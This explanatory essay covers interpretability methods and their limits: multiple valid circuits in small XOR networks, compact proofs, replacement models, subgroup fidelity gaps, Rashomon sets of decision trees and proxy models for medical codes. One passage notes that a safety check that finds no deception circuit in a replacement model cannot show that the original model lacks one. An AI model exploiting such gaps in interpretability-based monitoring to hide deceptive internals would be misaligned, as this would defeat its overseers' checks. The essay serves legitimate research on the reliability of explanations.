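Trained networks often have more units than their task needs, so several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and measured its "circuit error", the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. This is proxy error with the circuit as the proxy. They found 85 different circuits with zero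 circuit error.

They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are 1. It computes "a or b" if we count it as on from 1 upwards, and "a and b" if we count it as on only at 2. A reading of a whole circuit is valid if each neuron's gate is consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 altogether.

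Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. They counted 56 ways of writing XOR that would fit the network's depth and tested two of them. Both achieved a perfect IIA, with a total of 159 different assignments of their steps to neurons. So interchange interventions can separate A from B in a network with two hidden units but give perfect scores to two incompatible algorithms in a network with six.

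Statisticians call this property non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on single logic gates and found more explanations in the larger ones. When they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

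These tests are very easy to pass. XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit has few chances to fail, and a harder task might rule out many more circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, but that part had only three neurons per layer. Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, so we don't know how many explanations would pass there.

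One series of online posts repeated the circuit search on an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each hidden layer, and tested whether a wider range of inputs would single out one circuit. Several circuits again matched the network on all four standard inputs. Adding noise to the inputs or stretching them far beyond the training range, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), still didn't separate two of the best circuits. One of the two seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely on (0, 0), but the other matched the network's final answer more often.

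That network had seen noisy inputs in training. In another network, trained with almost no noise, the wider tests did separate the leading circuits but ranked them inconsistently. One circuit was more robust to noise, and another did better on stretched inputs. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions helped distinguish the circuits, but then tries another kind of test to get more definite answers.

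### Turning an explanation into a proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to use that understanding to prove something about it with less effort than checking every input. Compact proofs test explanations this way. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) applied them in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* to a task on which earlier researchers had reached different conclusions.

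The network receives two permutations of five items, x and y, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that each neuron helps to rule out a block of answers called a coset, such as all the permutations that move item 1 to position 3. Wu and colleagues found the patterns behind both proposals in every network they examined, but neither proposal fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer.

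In their own explanation, the network represents permutations by how they shuffle a small set of points. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and there is a neuron for each ordered pair of points. When the neurons' contributions are added up, the score for a candidate answer z depends only on

x⁻¹ z y⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. This expression is the permutation that moves nothing exactly when z is the correct answer. A network that fitted the explanation perfectly would therefore treat all 14,400 pairs alike. If it answered one pair correctly, it would answer all of them correctly.

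No trained network fits perfectly, so the proof has to allow for the differences:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Run the idealised network once to find its margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest.
3. For each input pair, use the two sets of weights to calculate the most by which the real network could fall short of that margin.
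4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible shortfall.

If the margin is 4 and the shortfall is at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. If the shortfall could be 5, the pair doesn't count, even if the network is right. The share of pairs that count is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Because the proof checks the explanation against the actual weights, a false explanation can weaken this guarantee but can't make it false.

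Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared this method with checking every pair and with a proof based on cosets.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not reported |

Although the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons measured the points along different directions, but the explanation requires a single shared direction. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

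### What a compact proof tests

Checking every pair takes about two seconds and gives the accuracy of these networks directly. The bound tests whether the explanation accounts for enough of the weights to make most of that checking unnecessary.

Proxy accuracy can't test whether a network works by the same rules. The rule "output the combined permutation" matches an accurate network on every pair, whatever the network's mechanism. But the rule contains no information about the weights, so nobody could use it to build the idealised network. Two networks with identical outputs and very different weights would have the same proxy accuracy under this rule, but the same explanation could give them very different bounds.

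A tight bound does guarantee high proxy accuracy, though. The real and idealised networks both answer correctly on every pair that counts towards the bound, so an accuracy bound of 95% means they disagree on at most 5% of pairs.

A bound of zero is much weaker evidence, because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open. The coset explanation's observations about individual neurons are correct, but many different networks would fit them, including some that do the task badly. Wu and colleagues add that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been stronger than necessary. Even a tight bound doesn't rule out another explanation that does as well. Wu and colleagues' own bounds were useful for accuracy but not for the networks' confidence in their answers. On another group, A5, 78% of the networks failed to fit the explanation.

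The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the first work on compact proofs, doesn't expect them to scale to large networks. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof must bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds to the possible error, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful. ARC proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts don't interact in any special way unless someone has found that they do. The resulting estimates can be much closer to a network's true accuracy, but they aren't guarantees and new evidence can overturn them.

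ARC also proposes a way to score such explanations, using a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. The rule "always true" has zero proxy error but doesn't explain why the output never changes. ARC counts how surprising the outputs are, in bits, and adds the bits needed to state the explanation:

- With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits.
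- The last gate is an "or", which is true for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.
- One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and the last gate joins them with "or", so the output must be true. Stating this costs 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

The score falls as the explanation accounts for more of the circuit's structure, although proxy error was zero from the start.

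### Replacement models

The same problem now affects research on large language models. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders or cross-layer transcoders (whose features can contribute to several later layers) to build a replacement model that reproduces the original's internal activations. They then look for circuits in the replacement because it is easier to read. But the replacement may reproduce the original's behaviour using features and circuits that the original doesn't have. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "the proxy fidelity problem".

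The replacement network may also lack circuits that the original has. Suppose the original is the XOR network with an or-unit and an and-unit, and the replacement computes XOR in B's way. A search of the replacement for a unit that detects when both inputs are 1 will find none, although the original has one. Barez and colleagues point out that if a safety check finds no circuit for deception in a replacement model, researchers can't conclude that the original has none.

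Replacement models are more constrained than rules fitted to outputs alone, because they have to match activations inside the network. A replacement for the XOR network that also had to reproduce the hidden units' values couldn't use B's terms instead. But a replacement can match the original's activations at certain points and still compute the steps between them differently.

Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions, with the replacement's features as the variables, to test a replacement or train it to pass. They also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how far its internal computations can differ from the original network's, given how well it reconstructs the activations. Both are proposals for future research, so for now a good reconstruction score doesn't establish whether the replacement works by the same mechanism as the original.

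### When matching outputs is enough

Predicting a network's outputs on inputs like those already tested doesn't require knowing its mechanism. Rule set B predicts every output of the unaltered XOR network correctly, just as rule set A does. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, in which an explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control. Several incompatible explanations can then be good enough at once. They point out a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

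This position is reasonable as long as people state the explanation's purpose and don't later use it for something else. An engineer who plans to remove part of the network, for example, needs more than matching outputs. If the engineer disables the and-unit in the XOR network, the output for (1, 1) changes from 0 to 1. Rule set A predicts this change, but B has no term for that unit. Claims that a network lacks some component also require evidence from its internals. Separately, even the outputs may stop matching on unfamiliar inputs.

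### What interventions can miss

Interventions give better evidence about mechanism than outputs do, but a wrong explanation can still pass them. Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation by altering networks trained on permutations and observing how accuracy changed. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't be using cosets in the proposed way, because 53 is prime, so the group has no smaller subgroups to build useful blocks from.

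| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both encodings | 100% | 99.69% |

The results are nearly the same in cases where the explanation is impossible, so they are weak evidence for it in other cases. An intervention helps choose between explanations only if they predict different results. Swapping the and-unit's value on (1, 1) was informative because A and B made opposite predictions.

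An intervention can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose a second XOR network has the same or-unit and and-unit, but its later layers output 1 whenever the two units have different values. It behaves like the original on all four inputs. Suppose we then run it on (0, 0) as the base, but give the and-unit the value it has on (1, 1). The or-unit is now off and the and-unit is on, which no real input can cause. The network outputs 1, whereas rule set A gives 0, so A's IIA for that unit falls to 15 out of 16. This counts against A if we want a description of everything the network's weights could do, but not if we only want a description of the network in normal use.

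The opposite error is also possible. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a "dormant" pathway that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. The intervention then changes the output as an explanation predicts, even though the network normally gets its answer another way. Researchers who had developed one of the intervention methods replied, in part, that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. This reply defends the explanations' usefulness, but not the claim that they describe how the network normally works.

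Interchange interventions also can't detect a consistent mislabelling. Suppose we replace one of the bits in the system that reads every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 with the bit it read from another image. The two flipped bits still have the same XOR as the handwritten digits, so the description "read the bits correctly, then take their XOR" gets a perfect IIA. To find the error, someone has to compare the bits themselves with the handwritten digits.

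The number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of possible input combinations. The XOR network has 16 swaps per variable, but a network with ten true-or-false inputs has more than a million. For larger networks, researchers have to estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs. A high IIA estimated this way has the same limits as a high proxy accuracy estimated from a sample.

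## What can a good average score hide?

Rules can match a network on 97% of inputs overall but on only 70% of those from one group. If the group makes up a tenth of the test set and the rules match the network perfectly on everyone else, the average is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%.

The proxy error within a group can be as high as the overall proxy error divided by the group's share of the inputs. With an overall error of 3%, a group that makes up 10% of the inputs can have an error of up to 30%. If the group makes up 3% of the inputs or less, the rules could fail to match the network's output for every member and still score 97% overall.

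Finding such a gap requires a separate score for each group and enough test inputs from each. With 1,000 test inputs, the overall score is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The smaller group's score is based on about 100 inputs and is uncertain by about nine points.

### Gaps between demographic groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for gaps of this kind in four data sets. They trained a neural network on each and approximated it in several ways. A small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM) each describe the whole network. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature. LIME explains one input at a time. None of the models received the person's sex or race as an input.

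The table shows how many percentage points the agreement for the worst-served group fell below the overall agreement.

| Prediction | Groups | Tree | GAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 11.5 | 13.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

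The gaps on the bar exam data are large, while most of the other gaps are about one point. Part of the difference may come from the number of groups, since the worst of five groups will usually look worse than the worst of two.

Comparing a group with the average can make a gap look smaller than it is. On the income data, LIME's agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower agreement was only 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the lower group's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the higher group's share of the people. That share must therefore be about a third, so LIME did worse on the larger group, which pulled the average down towards its own score.

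Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the gaps. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the examples it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets, but building the trees from equal numbers of examples per group didn't help on most of them. In a simulation of law school admissions, larger gaps in agreement led to larger gaps in the accuracy of an admissions officer's decisions. However, the simulation's figures for how explanations influence people came from studies of a different task.

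Equal proxy accuracy in every group still doesn't guarantee that the rules show how the network treats the groups. Suppose a network approves half the applicants in group A and half in group B. The rules make the same decisions, except that they approve another 10% of group A and refuse 10% of group B whom the network approves. Agreement is 90% in both groups, but the rules approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the network appears to favour group A by 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the error in the apparent gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting extra approvals as positive and extra refusals as negative.

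More recent work has mostly examined other kinds of explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found gender differences in how well methods score each part of a text's contribution to a language model's output. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) proposes a training method that penalises differences between groups in how well explanations match human judgment, which is separate from proxy accuracy. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) links poor explanations to a shortage of training data from minority groups, which makes the approximations more variable. This is plausible, but it can't explain the income data, where LIME did worse for the majority.

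### Equal scores, different features

A good score can also hide which features the network uses. Suppose a network flags patients for a kidney test if they have diabetes and ignores everything else. In the test data, every patient with diabetes takes a certain drug and nobody else does. Rule A flags patients with diabetes, while rule B flags patients who take the drug.

| Diabetes | Takes the drug | Patients in test data | Network | Rule A | Rule B |
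|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| No | No | 700 | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Yes | No | 0 | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| No | Yes | 0 | No flag | No flag | Flag |

Both rules have a proxy accuracy of 100%, but someone who read rule B would wrongly expect the network to ignore a newly diagnosed patient who hasn't started the drug. The correlation needn't be perfect for this to happen. If 20 of the 1,000 patients had diabetes but didn't take the drug, rule B would still score 98%.

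Unlike the two rule sets for the XOR network, these rules give different outputs on some possible inputs. The test data contain no records with diabetes but no drug, but running the network on such records would show which rules match its outputs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data sets Rudin has worked with, so a rule that names race could predict such a model's outputs fairly well. She argues that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She doesn't claim to know that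 COMPAS is independent of race, only that a close fit can't settle the question. Someone can also select a rule set that scores well but leaves out an objectionable dependence that the model does have.

### How much do equally good trees differ?

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) extracted a tree from the same model 100 times, generating new examples each time. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, but the method treats the model as a black box, so it would also work on a neural network. On simulated data, the extracted trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time. Generating more examples hardly changed this score, but it changed how much the trees resembled each other. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the method could generate up to a million examples per split.

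The structure varies because many splits are nearly tied. A tree algorithm chooses the split that best separates the classes in its sample, so a new sample can reverse the order of two similar splits. A different choice near the top then changes everything below it. The number of examples needed to tell two splits apart grows with the inverse square of the difference in how well they separate the classes, so a difference ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split, which may be far too few for its choices to be repeatable.

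Zhou and colleagues also extracted a screening test for severe depression from a forest trained on 836 people's answers to 88 questions. The extracted tree uses at most five questions and matches the forest in about 90% of cases. With up to 500,000 generated examples per split, 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree, while the other 14 would have given a reader a different description of the same forest.

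But repeatability doesn't show that the tree splits on the right features. In the earlier example, diabetes and the drug are exactly tied, however many patients the sample contains. An algorithm that always breaks ties by choosing the first column in the data would pick the same feature every time, whether or not the network uses it.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, list every tree that scores nearly as well as the best one, rather than repeating an extraction. This is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They fitted the trees to true labels, but the same search would work with a network's outputs as the labels. Like the M-of-N search, it adds a penalty for complexity to the error, here λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, a leaf must remove at least one percentage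 point of error to offset its penalty. On data about reoffending, with λ = 0.005, about a trillion trees score within 15% of the best.

Xin and colleagues then found each feature's lowest and highest importance across all the good trees, this time counting only those within 5% of the best score. In the reoffending data, features based on the number of past offences were very important to some trees. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, two features describing how often they go to bars were the most important in every good tree. Extracting only one tree doesn't show whether its main features are essential or whether other trees score nearly as well without them.

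The number of good trees varies widely between data sets. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) found one near-optimal tree for a data set on bank customers, two for a credit data set and more than 3.5 million for a data set called Jannis.

Other kinds of model can disagree just as much. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one example, the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across models with almost identical accuracy. The amount of disagreement also depends on how researchers measure it, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*.

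### Can anyone trust an explanation that is wrong one time in ten?

Rudin argues that an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. A person who receives an explanation doesn't know which kind of case theirs is. She concludes that they can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either. For high-stakes decisions, she would instead use a model simple enough to read. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

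Testing can show how accurate a model is even if nobody can explain it, so distrusting the explanation is not enough reason to distrust the model. Often the network has already made its decision, and then we can run the rules on the same input and discard the explanation if the outputs differ.

This check isn't available to someone who wants to predict the network's decision in advance. But they can still use a known error rate, especially if it is broken down by region. Suppose an extracted tree has two leaves:

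| | Share of inputs | Agreement with network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 80% | 99.5% |
| Leaf 2 | 20% | 52% |
| Overall | 100% | 90% |

Although the overall score is the one Rudin objects to, the tree is an excellent guide in leaf 1 and almost useless in leaf 2. Johansson and colleagues estimated fidelity separately for two rules, and the estimates differed almost as much. A region can also be a range of a feature's values, such as an income group in Eshbaugh's housing experiment.

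Neither remedy answers Rudin's objection about features. Rule B would pass the check for every patient in the test data and have a perfect score in every region, but it would still give each flagged patient the wrong reason. Her objection therefore matters most when the explanation is meant to tell someone the reason for a decision. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would at least make their purpose clear.

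### A proxy for each of 8,922 medical codes

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) respond to Rudin in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. They accept that no approximation matches its model perfectly, and propose measuring how closely a proxy matches to judge whether it is good enough for a given use. For a high-stakes prediction, they would also check that the proxy and the network agree on that prediction.

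Wood-Doughty and colleagues studied DR-CAML, a network that reads hospital discharge summaries and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For each code, they trained a separate linear model, or proxy, to predict the network's probability from the words in the summary. They call the proxies "faithful by design" because they were trained on the network's outputs, not the correct codes. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the correct codes and measured how well it matched the network, a control that few rule-extraction papers include.

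They used two main measures of agreement. If one case is picked at random from those to which the network assigned the code and another from those to which it didn't, AUC is the chance that the proxy gives the first a higher value. F1 combines precision and recall, and requires a threshold for deciding when the proxy assigns a code.

| Agreement with network | Proxies | Model trained on correct codes |
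|---|---|---|
| AUC, all decisions pooled | 0.995 | 0.936 |
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| F1, all decisions pooled | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| F1, averaged over codes | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that the proxies are "quite faithful", which is true of how they rank cases but not of which codes they assign. The pooled F1 implies that the network and the proxies agreed on only about 26% of the codes that either assigned. For the model trained on the correct codes, the figure is 21%.

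The two measures can differ this much because F1 depends on the threshold and AUC doesn't. Suppose a proxy outputs 0.4 whenever the network assigns the code and 0.1 otherwise. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it never assigns the code, so its F1 is zero. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 although the proxies' outputs aren't true probabilities, so a better threshold might raise the F1 scores considerably. They leave this for future work.

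The average over codes is even lower because it gives rare codes as much weight as common ones. Some rare codes may never appear in the test set, and their F1 would then usually count as zero. The published scores all combine the 8,922 codes, so they don't show which proxies are reliable. A hospital that wanted to use the proxy for one diagnosis would need that code's own score.
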